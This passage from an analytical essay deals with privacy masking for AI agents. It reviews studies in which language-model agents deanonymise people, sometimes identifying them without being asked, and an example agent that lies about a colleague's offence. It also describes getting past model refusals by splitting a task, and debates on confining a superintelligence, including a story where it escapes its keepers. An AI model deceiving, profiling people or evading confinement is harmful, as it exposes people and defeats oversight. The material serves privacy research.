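| Gave a false equivalent | 0.22 | 3.9 points | 0.764 |

False equivalents kept 98.5 per cent of the usefulness of unprotected replies, against 86.6 per cent when the agent left the fact out. They also held up best under questioning. Vague answers sounded evasive, and when the recipient asked again, the models tended to give answers closer to the truth. Xiao and colleagues conclude that false equivalents offer the best balance, but leaving the fact out leaked less private information with all seven models.

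A false equivalent is also a lie, or close to one. Xiao and colleagues call it managing disclosure, and limit it to facts about the user when the recipient doesn't need the exact value. They exclude medical, legal and safety-critical settings, so Helen's agent could not give the clinic a false birth date. But one of their own examples goes beyond facts about the user. Asked about a colleague's disciplinary case, the agent names someone else as the culprit and makes up a milder offence for him.

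The choice of strategy explained only 1 per cent of the variation in the combined score, while differences between scenarios explained 98.4 per cent. In many cases the fact either came out or stayed hidden whatever the agent wrote. For example, an employee's request for a schedule that fits around chemotherapy more or less discloses the illness.

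## The case that a capable model can infer what was masked

People who doubt that masking protects much generalise from cases like the request for a schedule that fits around chemotherapy. They argue that a name is only one of many facts that help identify a person, and that a well-informed reader can combine the facts left after a tool removes the name.

The argument involves three abilities that people often confuse. Attribute inference means guessing a fact about Helen Marsh, re-identification means naming her, and a reconstruction attack tries to recover the exact hidden words, such as her sister's phone number. A model might guess from the lighthouse that Helen lives on the coast without knowing who she is, and somebody with a list of lighthouse keepers could name her without learning the phone number. Success at guessing facts is weak evidence that a model can recover exact values,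 because it can infer a good deal from context about where a person lives but almost nothing about the digits of a phone number.

### Four details and 67 million people

Suppose someone in Britain writes a message, and take the population to be 67 million. Their name is masked, but they mention that they live in Cornwall, teach at a secondary school, have twins and cycle to work. The shares in this table are illustrative.

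| What the reader learns | Share of remaining people who fit | People left | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 67,000,000 | 26.0 |
| Lives in Cornwall | 1 in 120 | 558,000 | 19.1 |
| Teaches at a secondary school | 1 in 300 | 1,860 | 10.9 |
| Has twins | 1 in 60 | 31 | 5.0 |
| Cycles to work | 1 in 30 | 1 | 0 |

The table is based on Bayes' rule. Before reading the message, an attacker has no reason to suspect one resident more than another, so each has a probability of 1 in 67 million. The attacker then multiplies each person's probability by the chance that they would have written this detail, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the author is telling the truth, that chance is zero for anyone outside Cornwall, so the probability for each of the 558,000 people who remain rises to 1 in 558,000. After four details, the attacker expects about one person to fit,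 but that is an average, so there might be two or three such teachers.

Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, call the number of people who fit *k* and calculate it by multiplying the population by the probability of the whole combination. Here that gives:

```
k = 67,000,000 × P(Cornwall) × P(teacher | Cornwall)
    × P(twins | teacher, Cornwall)
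    × P(cycles | twins, teacher, Cornwall)
```

The vertical bar means "given", so each share must apply to the people still left. For example, parents of twins make up a larger share of teachers than of the whole population, which includes children. Ignoring such links can badly distort the estimate. One post's author mentioned being autistic and having social anxiety. A model assumed that 10 per cent of people have social anxiety, but the rate among autistic people was 50 per cent, so this step alone made its estimate five times too low.

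The last column gives the base-2 logarithm of *k*, the number of times the group of people who fit the details must still be halved to leave one person. Masking the author's name doesn't change the result because the calculation never uses it. Masking "Cornwall" as well would enlarge the group, but only by the factor that Cornwall had reduced it, and about 124 people in the country would still fit the other three details.

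A language model can do all of this without consulting a census. In Zheng and colleagues' method, the model picks out the details, decides which depend on which, and estimates each share from what it learned in training. Its estimates of single shares were wrong by about 17 per cent on average. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the final *k* was within a factor of five of a careful human calculation for 73 per cent of texts. The method is meant to warn people before they post, and *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) describes how software could use the same estimate when rewriting a request to a model. An attacker could also use it. But Zheng and colleagues point out that a *k* of 1 doesn't mean anyone on the internet could name the author. The attacker must already know the teacher or find a source that lists the same details beside a name.

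The table also treats each detail as a stated fact, but much of what people write only hints at facts, and how much a hint reveals depends on what the reader knows. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 worked out that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where hook turns are more common than elsewhere.

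An example with invented numbers shows how much background knowledge matters. Suppose one forum user in fifty lives in Melbourne, and people there are 200 times as likely as others to mention a hook turn. A comment that mentions one raises the odds that its author lives in Melbourne from 1:49 to about 4:1, or a probability of 80 per cent. A reader who has never heard of a hook turn wouldn't recognise the clue, so their estimate would stay at 2 per cent. A model that has read about traffic rules, school terms and local food around the world can find clues in many such remarks, which a detector that looks for names, places and dates would miss.

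### From voter lists to film ratings

Researchers showed long before language models that a few details about a person can reveal their name when combined with a second source. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) describes buying the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. The list gave each voter's name, address, postcode, birth date and sex. Hospital records that American states shared or sold had no names, but they often included postcode, birth date and sex, so anyone with both sources could try to match them.

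Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that these three items are together unique for 87 per cent of Americans, the upper end of the range that Pilán and colleagues cite. The figure was 53 per cent with the town in place of the postcode, and 18 per cent with the county. Golle repeated the postcode calculation on the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63 per cent, the lower end of the range.

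Simple arithmetic makes such high figures less surprising. Cook (2018), in *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate*, assumes an average zip code has 9,330 people. If everyone is under 78, there are 78 × 365 × 2 = 56,940 combinations of birth date and sex, so most combinations belong to nobody. If birth dates are spread evenly, the chance that none of the other 9,329 people shares a given person's combination is (1 − 1/56,940)^9,329, or about 85 per cent.

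A person's tastes can also identify them. Netflix released film ratings from 480,189 subscribers for a public competition, with random numbers in place of usernames. Some subscribers had also rated films under their real names on the Internet Movie Database, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) matched the two sets of ratings, identified the records of known users and uncovered their apparent political preferences. Their method gave more weight to rarely rated films and tolerated some errors in what the attacker knew.

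This took expertise, and Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* whether a general-purpose agent could replace it. They gave agents plain instructions, 1,000 anonymous Netflix records and a few of one subscriber's ratings, with errors added. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for Claude 4.5 and between 56 and 60 per cent for the original method, depending on its settings. With eight ratings, every method was right at least 97 per cent of the time.

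### Guessing facts from forum posts

Because ordinary writing lacks the neat columns of voter lists and film ratings, it was protected from this kind of matching until models could read it. In the first large demonstration of this ability, Staab and colleagues gave nine models 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked for each author's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income.

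The researchers had already read the comments and recorded every fact they could work out, which took about 112 hours. They could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for the hardest cases, while the models were given only the comments. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5 per cent of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2 per cent. Larger models generally did better. The smallest version of Llama 2 scored 51 per cent and the largest 66 per cent. Staab and colleagues estimate that a model does this work 240 times as fast as a person and at a hundredth of the cost.

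These scores measure agreement with careful human readers, since nobody asked the Reddit users themselves. They also leave out facts the readers couldn't find. Of 4,160 possible answers (eight facts about each of 520 people), the researchers were sure enough to count only 1,066, about a quarter. They had also picked forums where people were likely to reveal such things. The study therefore shows that a model finds most of what an attentive person would find, cheaply enough to make profiling everyone worthwhile.

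The researchers then masked the comments with a commercial Microsoft tool, which replaced names, places, organisations, dates, ages and other numbers with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86 per cent to 55 per cent. Masking protected authors most when they had stated a fact outright, and accuracy on the easiest answers fell from 85 to 44 per cent. Accuracy on the hardest answers fell only from 69 to 62 per cent, though there were at most 23 of them.

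*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system, a team of four agents called AutoProfiler, extracted personal facts with 85 to 92 per cent accuracy. That is a modest gain on GPT-4, if the figures are comparable at all. The bigger change since 2023 has been in using such facts to identify a person by name.

### From facts to a name

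Lermen and colleagues began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, usernames and links. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67 per cent) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

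Because nobody can see inside a commercial search engine, the researchers also built a procedure that they could study step by step:

1. A model extracts telling traits from a person's posts, such as a job, a city or an unusual hobby.
2. Software converts each profile into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar profiles get similar numbers, and retrieves the closest candidates.
3. A reasoning model compares the candidates with the target and picks the best match.
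4. The system scores its confidence in each match, so that an attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

They tested this on three datasets and compared it with versions of the Netflix method adapted to each. Recall here is the share of people the attacker matches correctly, and precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right.

| Task | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Netflix method at 99% precision |
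|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Match a user's posts in Reddit's main film forum to their posts in smaller film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match a Reddit user's older comments to newer ones, at least a year apart | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

Lermen and colleagues report up to 68 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision, against near zero for the best older method. The LinkedIn test reached 68 per cent when they cut the pool to 1,000 accounts. In the film test, where the system could use only opinions about films, people were much easier to match when they had mentioned more films. At 90 per cent precision, the system matched 3 per cent of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

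Most of the gain at high precision came from the comparison step. In the LinkedIn test, retrieving the closest profile gave a recall of 4.4 per cent at 99 per cent precision, and letting a model reason about the candidates raised it to 45.1 per cent. In the film test, giving the model more time to reason doubled recall at the same precision, from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent. These results suggest that better reasoning will make these attacks stronger.

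Lermen and colleagues describe several limits. People who link their accounts publicly probably reveal more than people who want to stay hidden. Two halves of one Reddit account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. The models may have seen some of the posts in training, although memory alone wouldn't explain why more reasoning helps. The researchers expect the models to correctly identify a smaller share of ordinary accounts, but see no reason for wrong guesses to be more common. This expectation is plausible, but they couldn't test it on people whose identity nobody knows.

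The details they left in the Hacker News profiles matter more to the dispute about masking. Their rules removed anything that would lead straight to the author in a search, but kept universities, colleagues' names and local cafés. A good detector would hide most of these. Maier and colleagues masked everything their detectors flagged, and found that an attacker rarely ranked the right person first. The Hacker News results show that removing the author's own name protects very little, but not how much a thorough detector would leave for a model to work with.

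### Text that somebody had really redacted

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) provides a closer test. It used interviews Anthropic published in December 2025, in which an AI tool asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details from the transcripts. Li found 24 scientists who mentioned published work and used a model with web search to look for it. The model found the right publication for six of them, at less than 50 cents and about four minutes per interview. Some of these publications were theses with a single author, so finding them identified the scientist. Li got around the models' refusals by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks.

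Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the scientists without splitting the job. They judged that the agent named nine correctly and two wrongly, and it refused or gave no answer for the other 22. They cannot fully verify the nine, who make up 7 per cent of the 125 scientists even if all nine are right. Research is also unusually easy to trace, because a published paper describes the same project and names its authors. There is no such paper about Helen's knee, though a local newspaper may well have written about the lighthouse.

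Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Ko and colleagues tested text even closer to what a masking tool sends out. They took 30 ChatGPT conversations from a group of at most twelve people, chosen because they touched on private matters, and replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders. An agent with web search correctly named one person by combining a rough location, an employer, a research topic and the timing of career events. Most of the other conversations led only to a broad group. Placeholders can therefore fail to hide someone's identity even when the detector finds the identifiers it is meant to find, but one success among 30 selected conversations doesn't suggest that they usually fail.

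A model may be able to identify some people from their writing style, without any search. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports giving Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from unpublished work and asking who wrote it. Claude gave the right name, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other well-known writers. The result was the same on a friend's computer. In *Claude knows who you are*, a much less prominent blogger reports repeating the experiment with the same result. These are anecdotes about people who have published a good deal under their own names. The ability also varies between models. A commenter on *Claude doesn't know who you are* got worse results with another model than with Opus 4.7 on a small set of samples, and another commenter suspects that the later stages of training determine whether a model shows the ability. If so, a model that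 fails such a test may still be able to recognise the writer.

### When nobody asks for a name

All these attackers were trying to identify somebody, whereas the clinic's agent only has to book an appointment. But the attack consists of summarising, searching and comparing records, which agents also do in ordinary work. For this reason, Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers could reliably detect and block the attack.

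Ko and colleagues looked for such inferences in agents with a harmless task. They wrote 60 scenarios, each with two tables of ten invented people. Only one table was anonymous, and exactly one person appeared in both. In one scenario, the user asked whether customers who review products also spend more. In another version of that scenario, the user asked the agent to find anyone who was in both tables. The researchers counted a link if the agent picked out the right person at any point in the conversation.

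| Model | Harmless task | Asked to find a match | Harmless task, told to protect privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 77% | 92% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 85% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 48% | 5% |

The table distinguishes a model's ability to find the match from its tendency to do so unasked. GPT-5 could usually find the match but seldom did so unless asked. Claude 4.5 found it in most cases, whether or not it was asked. An instruction not to link people across the tables nearly stopped all three models from doing so, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agents completed, from 97 to 92 per cent for Claude 4.5 and from 87 to 77 per cent for GPT-5.

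This is direct evidence that agents make such links without an explicit request, but the scenarios made linking easy. The researchers chose tasks that required both tables, so comparing people across them was a natural way to start. Each table had ten people, and the matching entries shared two rare details. The researchers also scripted the conversations to draw out a guess about identity, even in the harmless version. The 77 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often a clinic's agent would work out who Helen is. The figure may also miss some links that the agents made, because it counts only those they wrote down.

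When an agent is only doing its job, the privacy risk from such a conclusion depends largely on where the agent sends or records it. If the clinic's agent searched the web for the lighthouse to check the travel time, the search company would receive the most identifying detail in the email. If the agent wrote Helen's real name in its notes, the name would appear in the provider's logs even though the detector had missed nothing.

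An agent also gathers details by asking questions. Li found that several scientists became identifiable only through their answers to the AI interviewer's follow-up questions. A privacy instruction can restrain the agent, but not anyone who later obtains the masked text. Li warns that more of the scientists may become identifiable as their papers come out and models improve, and the same risk applies to any masked message that a provider keeps.

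## The dispute over keeping a more capable AI ignorant

The clinic masks Helen Marsh's name so that another company can't read it. Some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed withholding information for a different reason: an AI that knows little about people and their world would have fewer ways to harm them. They were mostly thinking of superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, and they wrote before anyone built agents on language models. The dispute is over whether better reasoning can always make up for missing facts. This matters to the clinic because it determines whether any of the details it masks will stay hidden however good later models become.

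### Sealing the machine off

*The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk the philosopher David Chalmers gave that year, lists four rules for how people might create such a system safely: create the AI in a simulated world, provide no "red pills" (ways out, as in the film *The Matrix*), allow no input from outside, and go slowly. People would watch how the AI behaved in the simulation before deciding whether to let it into the real world.

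Chalmers developed the argument in a paper the following year. The ban on outside input matters because an AI that read human texts could learn how people think, and so how to influence whoever was watching it. He would therefore withhold almost everything about humanity, including any hint that someone designed the AI's world.

Chalmers also concedes that perfectly sealing off a simulated world is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI must affect people to be useful, and people learn something from it as soon as they observe it. Some information also gets in, because the simulated world reflects its makers' choices. He still recommends the method for early, weaker systems. If they behaved well, their makers could allow limited communication and later give them access to the physical world.

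In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) tried to state Chalmers's problem more precisely and proposed a protocol for confining an AI more securely. He hoped only that confinement might delay the harm while people benefited from the system.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a less isolated design, an "oracle" AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The design restricts what the AI does more than what it knows, since an AI that has never read any biology can't answer many questions about a new drug.

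Bostrom discussed ignorance more directly in *Superintelligence* (2014), under the name "stunting", which means limiting an AI's mental faculties or the information it gets. According to a summary of the chapter published by IEET, a technology ethics think tank, the right amount is hard to choose because an AI with too many limits is just another piece of dumb software, while one with too few may find a way to overcome them.

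Bostrom doubts that giving a very able AI facts about a single harmless subject, such as peptide chemistry, would keep it ignorant of other subjects. The AI could infer from a list of molecular masses, each accurate to six decimal places, that somebody owns an instrument precise enough to measure them and that an industry exists which can build such instruments. Gaps in the list might show what the chemists hadn't yet managed to do. The AI could also study its own code and circuits, which people designed. Bostrom would therefore use information limits only as an extra precaution during development.

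Even a limit that works may help only temporarily. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book, points out that a less careful developer could build an AI without such limits. But the post also suggests that this view may be too pessimistic, because a restricted AI might be almost as useful as an unrestricted one, or might help people reach a more stable situation.

### A message from the stars

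The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued against the idea that giving a machine little data keeps it harmless, in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). The story is set on an Earth where the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests and one person in a thousand is as gifted as Einstein. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one star each second. Each gets brighter or dimmer by a factor of 256, so people can record the sequence as ones and zeros.

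They soon notice that the bits fall into groups of 32 and that the pattern roughly repeats after 512 groups, which suggests a picture arriving row by row. The full picture takes a month and a half to arrive and contains about four million bits, or half a megabyte. Physicists then spend ten years asking what kind of world would look like that. Their best theory describes objects in a five-dimensional space, projected onto a flat grid. To check that they haven't just fitted a theory to the data, they show gifted students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the other 224.

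A second picture arrives after ten years and shows that some of the objects have moved. The physicists revise their equations when the third arrives ten years later, because it is the first to show how the motion changes. By the fifth, they can predict almost exactly what they will see. Millennia later, creatures in the pictures begin making signs next to objects, apparently to teach the people on Earth a word for "rock".

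It now becomes clear that humanity stands for the AI and the aliens for its keepers. The humans live in a simulation and think so much faster than the aliens that half a billion years of human history pass in three alien days. The aliens never realise how much they have revealed, and they lose control of what they made.

The argument depends on the confined mind's speed and skill. A keeper naturally judges a message by what another keeper could learn from it in a few minutes. The confined mind has far more subjective time to study the message and can test many more explanations. It also learns about the keepers from what they choose to send. The humans, for example, conclude from the lesson about rocks that the aliens aren't very bright.

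In the story's commentary, Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to what any intelligence can infer from evidence. Each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and a bit with no connection to a fact provides no information about it. But he claims that human thinkers come nowhere near these limits, so the limits offer little comfort to someone trying to keep a more capable AI ignorant.

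The story gives its humans advantages that a confined AI might not have. They already had thousands of years of science when the first star flickered, and they could test ideas about space and motion in their own world. The aliens also wanted to communicate, unlike someone who is hiding facts from an AI.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Alongside the story, Yudkowsky claimed more specifically that a perfect reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's older theory, he said, but Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

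Fifteen years later, the computational physicist titotal argued in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that this is wrong or at least misleading. titotal grants that the first few frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre shift more than points near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame makes it possible to detect acceleration. But each further frame adds less, and the two-thousandth adds almost nothing.

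More footage wouldn't help much, because the decisive evidence is too faint for a webcam. In Newton's theory, every mass attracts every other, so two apples side by side should drift together. titotal takes two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart:

```
force        = G × m × m / r²
             = 6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5²  ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons
acceleration = force / m                       ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s²
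```

In ten seconds, each apple would move about 1.3 billionths of a metre. The figure titotal gives is more than ten times smaller, apparently because of an error in dividing by the mass. No webcam could detect either distance. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the force between the two apples. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

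The webcam does show both apples speeding up equally in the same direction, but many theories explain that. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To explain it by masses attracting each other, the AI would have to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Astronomers did it with long records of Mercury's orbit and photographs of starlight passing close to the sun during an eclipse.

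titotal then reveals that the two pictures in the post, an apple and some grass, are computer graphics. The software that made them contains neither theory of gravity, so an AI that deduced general relativity from them would be wrong about the world it was looking at.

Several readers disagreed in the comments on titotal's post. One argued that general relativity may be no more complicated than Newton's theory, since its central equation fits on a short line. The commenter said Newton's theory looks simpler partly because it is easier to calculate with, which is a poor guide to whether it is true. titotal accepted that Einstein's theory was the simplest explanation of everything Einstein knew, including the behaviour of light, but replied that an AI with three frames would know none of that. The commenter chose not to defend the claim about three frames.

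Another commenter raised a difficulty for both theories. A law of gravity alone doesn't predict the colour of a pixel. The AI must also work out that a camera exists and that it is on a planet with apples. These "bridge rules" may take far more information to describe than the law does, so the AI might prefer a clumsier law that needs fewer of them. Others thought the rules would fit into a few megabytes, and nobody settled the point.

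Further comments on the post depend on which reasoner people have in mind. AIXI is a mathematical ideal that has unlimited computing power and weighs every explanation a computer could express, so it might find patterns that no machine we could build would find. One reader observed that fake pictures are also evidence, because somebody intelligent must have made them. On another reading, Yudkowsky meant only that a mind could extract much more from the message than a person who glances at it, not that it could extract information the message doesn't contain.

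titotal has the better case on the apple. The weaker version of the claim survives, though. A summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* says that one or two frames would reveal principles comparable to Galileo's account of falling bodies, which describes how things fall without saying why. titotal allows nearly as much, given a few more frames.

The reply also supports the case for keeping an AI ignorant less than it may seem to, because titotal admits that no real AI would be as constrained as one with only two or three pictures. A language model starts work at the clinic having already read a large part of what people have written. It is much more like the story's humans, with their thousands of years of science, than like a blank mind in front of a webcam.

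### What no computation can add

A theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, makes part of this dispute exact. Let X be the hidden fact, Y everything the model observes, and Z anything it computes from Y, such as its best guess. Then:

```
if X → Y → Z, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)
```

I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, which is the average number of bits by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The arrows mean that X can affect Z only through Y. No computation on the observations can increase the information they carry about the hidden fact.

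The proof is short. The information that Y and Z together carry about X can be split up in two ways:

```
I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y)
           = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)
```

Since the model computed Z from Y, anyone who already has Y learns nothing more about X from Z, so I(X; Z | Y) is zero. That leaves I(X; Z) = I(X; Y) − I(X; Y | Z). The last term can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't be larger than I(X; Y).

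Suppose the clinic's calendar has an eight-character password, with each character drawn at random from 62 letters and digits. There are 62⁸ possible passwords, about 218 trillion. The masking software replaces the password with [PASSWORD_1], and nothing else the model sees depends on it. I(X; Y) is therefore zero, and any model, however capable, has about a 1 in 218 trillion chance of guessing the password.

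Now suppose the clinic serves eight towns with equal numbers of patients and hides each patient's town. Four bus routes run to the clinic, each from two of the towns, and a patient mentions coming on route 4. A model that saw the timetable in training can narrow the patient's town down to two, while a reader who doesn't know the routes learns nothing about it.

| Hidden fact | What the model sees | Possible values before | Possible values after | Bits gained |
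|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random password | [PASSWORD_1] | 218 trillion | 218 trillion | 0 |
| Random password | A log with its last two characters | 218 trillion | 57 billion | 11.9 |
| Town, timetable unknown | "Route 4" | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Town, timetable known | "Route 4" | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The masked email is the same in both bus examples, but the model's background knowledge differs. If K stands for that knowledge, the limit becomes I(X; Z | K) ≤ I(X; Y | K). In these examples, the right-hand side is 2 bits with the timetable and zero without it. The clinic controls Y but has little control over K, because somebody else trained the model. Even with the timetable, though, the model can't work out which of the two towns is correct, however long it thinks.

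The password is hard to guess because it was chosen at random. If a receptionist had made it from the name of the street and the year the clinic opened, it would be linked to facts that a model may well know. Jathanna uses the same reasoning to claim that a larger model is no better than a smaller one at recovering a true name from a randomly drawn surrogate.

The inequality limits what any model can infer, but a given model may infer far less. A well-encrypted letter can contain everything needed to recover the original, for someone able to try every key, yet be unreadable in practice. Similarly, a stronger model may expose a secret that today's models miss, unless the text carries no information about it.

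The theorem also covers only computation on Y. An agent adds to Y when it looks up the bus company's website or asks the patient another question. So titotal's point that physics advanced through experiments is less reassuring when an agent has tools, because it can collect the observation it lacks.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) uses a similar idea against Bostrom's scenario in which an AI rapidly becomes superintelligent by rewriting itself. To do this, the AI would have to get rapidly better at predicting the world, and Benthall uses a model of a Bayesian reasoner to argue that self-modification can improve prediction only so far. Yudkowsky had already answered this kind of argument by saying that a limit may exist and still be much too high to protect anyone. Both can accept the data processing inequality, but they disagree about how much information about the world ordinary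 data contains and how much of it a real machine could extract. The inequality doesn't determine either amount.

### Useful work needs information

The inequality also limits how useful an answer people can expect when they withhold information. A useful answer often depends on the hidden fact, and such an answer carries information about that fact. The observations must have carried at least as much, because the answer can't carry more than they did.

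Suppose the clinic sends patients over sixty to a nurse first, and half its patients are over sixty. An agent that always sends patients to the right place reveals one bit of information about each patient's age. It must therefore have received at least one bit about age, so masking cannot hide age from it completely.

But the AI needs only one bit, a yes or no. If the patients' ages are spread over eighty years, a birth date is one of about 29,000 possible days, or nearly 15 bits. A program on the clinic's own computer that returns only yes or no withholds the other 14 or so. When someone can specify a task this exactly, keeping the AI ignorant hardly makes it less useful.

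Keeping a model ignorant conflicts with making it competent when nobody knows in advance which facts will matter, as with the extra "i" that Attic's security agent noticed. An operator who wants a model to notice such things has to show it details whose use is unclear, and some of those details will help it infer what the operator meant to hide. The broad knowledge that makes the model good at the job usually also makes these clues more informative.

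A commenter on *Superintelligence 13* proposed avoiding the problem by having a censor remove computers, chip design, genetics, explosives and several other topics from everything the AI read. The censor would also delete any program code the AI came up with on its own. The commenter granted that such an AI would have limited uses but thought it would make an excellent household or service robot. Another reader replied that understanding structured instructions is probably part of general intelligence. A robot that can follow a recipe, repeating one step until the dough is smooth and adding water if it is too dry, already has the basic ideas of programming.

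Removing a narrower subject may reduce a model's competence less. O'Brien and colleagues filtered dual-use biology out of a model's training data. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model could piece such a subject together from neighbouring ones. The theory gives most reason to doubt that a fact can be kept from a model when the fact is a general truth about the world, because general truths are connected to many other things. For example, a chemist's unpublished method follows from the same chemistry that appears in textbooks.

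Random facts are the easiest to keep from a more capable model, and an operator can sometimes make a secret random. If the clinic's manager always checks the agent's work just after the monthly accounts, a model that can see the calendar might predict the next check. The model can't predict the day from the manager's habits if the manager chooses it by rolling dice, although the check might still look different from ordinary work once it begins.

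## How much ability is lost, and whether stronger models lose less

Withholding details from a model usually makes it perform worse, but experiments have produced conflicting results about which models lose the most ability. When Deußer and colleagues put placeholders into ordinary benchmark questions, the more capable models lost more points. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) replaced every name in a set of planning problems with a random string, and the most capable model lost the smallest share of its score. An operator who masks data for an agent would reach opposite conclusions about how well the next generation of models will handle masked text, depending on which result they used.

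### Placeholders in eleven benchmarks

Deußer and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks covering school science, medicine, translation and other areas. Each model answered every question twice, once as written and once with numbered placeholders for names, places, sums of money and similar details. Software put the original details back into the answers before they were scored. The averages below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are calculated from the published scores.

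| Model | Unmasked | Masked | Points lost | Share of own score lost | Points lost without the retrieval benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.9 | 63.0 | 6.9 | 9.9% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.5 | 57.7 | 6.8 | 10.6% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 8.6% | 2.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 50.0 | 45.7 | 4.3 | 8.5% | 2.3 |
| Teuken-7B | 28.3 | 26.0 | 2.3 | 8.0% | 0.3 |

In the retrieval benchmark, RGB, the model has to find the answer to a question in a set of passages, some of them irrelevant. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. On the other benchmarks, no model's score fell by more than ten points.

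The loss depended a good deal on the form of masking. On long stories that take several steps of reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 with bare category labels such as [CITY], and 0.52 with redaction. The study gives the model's unmasked score as 0.73 in one place and 0.70 in another, so placeholders lowered the score by either 0.03 or nothing. Redaction can't be reversed, so some of the loss measured with it may come from answers that the software couldn't restore before scoring.

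Telling GPT-4o mini that somebody had anonymised the text, and asking it to answer as well as it could, made no consistent difference.

Two of the questions show different ways masking can hurt performance. One asked what happens in a solar eclipse, and the tool masked "Earth" and "Sun" but not "Moon". The model switched from the right answer to one in which the shadow of one masked place falls on another. A careful reader could still have answered correctly, because only one option has the Moon blocking anything.

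The other question said that the euro had gone from $1.36 to $1.40 and asked what this meant. Placeholders hid both prices, so the model couldn't tell which was higher. It assumed that a euro now cost more dollars, then concluded that the euro had lost value. Better reasoning would have removed the contradiction but couldn't have recovered the prices, so the best available reply was that the question couldn't be answered without them.

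### Did the stronger models really lose more?

In the study by Deußer and colleagues, stronger models lost more points when a tool hid specific names and facts, but a model that scores 28 has fewer points to lose than one that scores 70. Teuken scored zero on the school-science benchmark even without masking, so it had no points to lose there. As a share of each model's own score, the losses ranged only from 8 to 11 per cent. The paper concludes that more capable models lose more because they rely more on such details, but with five models and so small a range, it gives little reason to think that capability itself made the difference.

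RGB also accounts for more than half of every model's total loss. The size of the RGB loss is hard to explain, because a model could answer with a placeholder from the passages and the software would restore the name. The tool may have given the same person different labels in the question and the passages, or hidden a number that the model needed to choose between passages. Older models may also have been bad at answering with placeholders. The experiment doesn't separate these possible causes.

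Some of the damage came from the privacy filter hiding text it had no reason to hide, such as mentions of the Earth. It also replaced NASA with an invented organisation, TerraSource, and in a question about an infertile man it replaced "his wife" with the name Azalea Kahler. It hid three of that question's four possible answers. The model chose the only one it could read and got full marks, although the study lists a different answer as correct.

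Scoring caused further errors. On a question about a Mars rover, the model chose the right option both before and after masking. It scored zero before masking, when it wrote out the whole option, and full marks afterward, when it gave only the letter.

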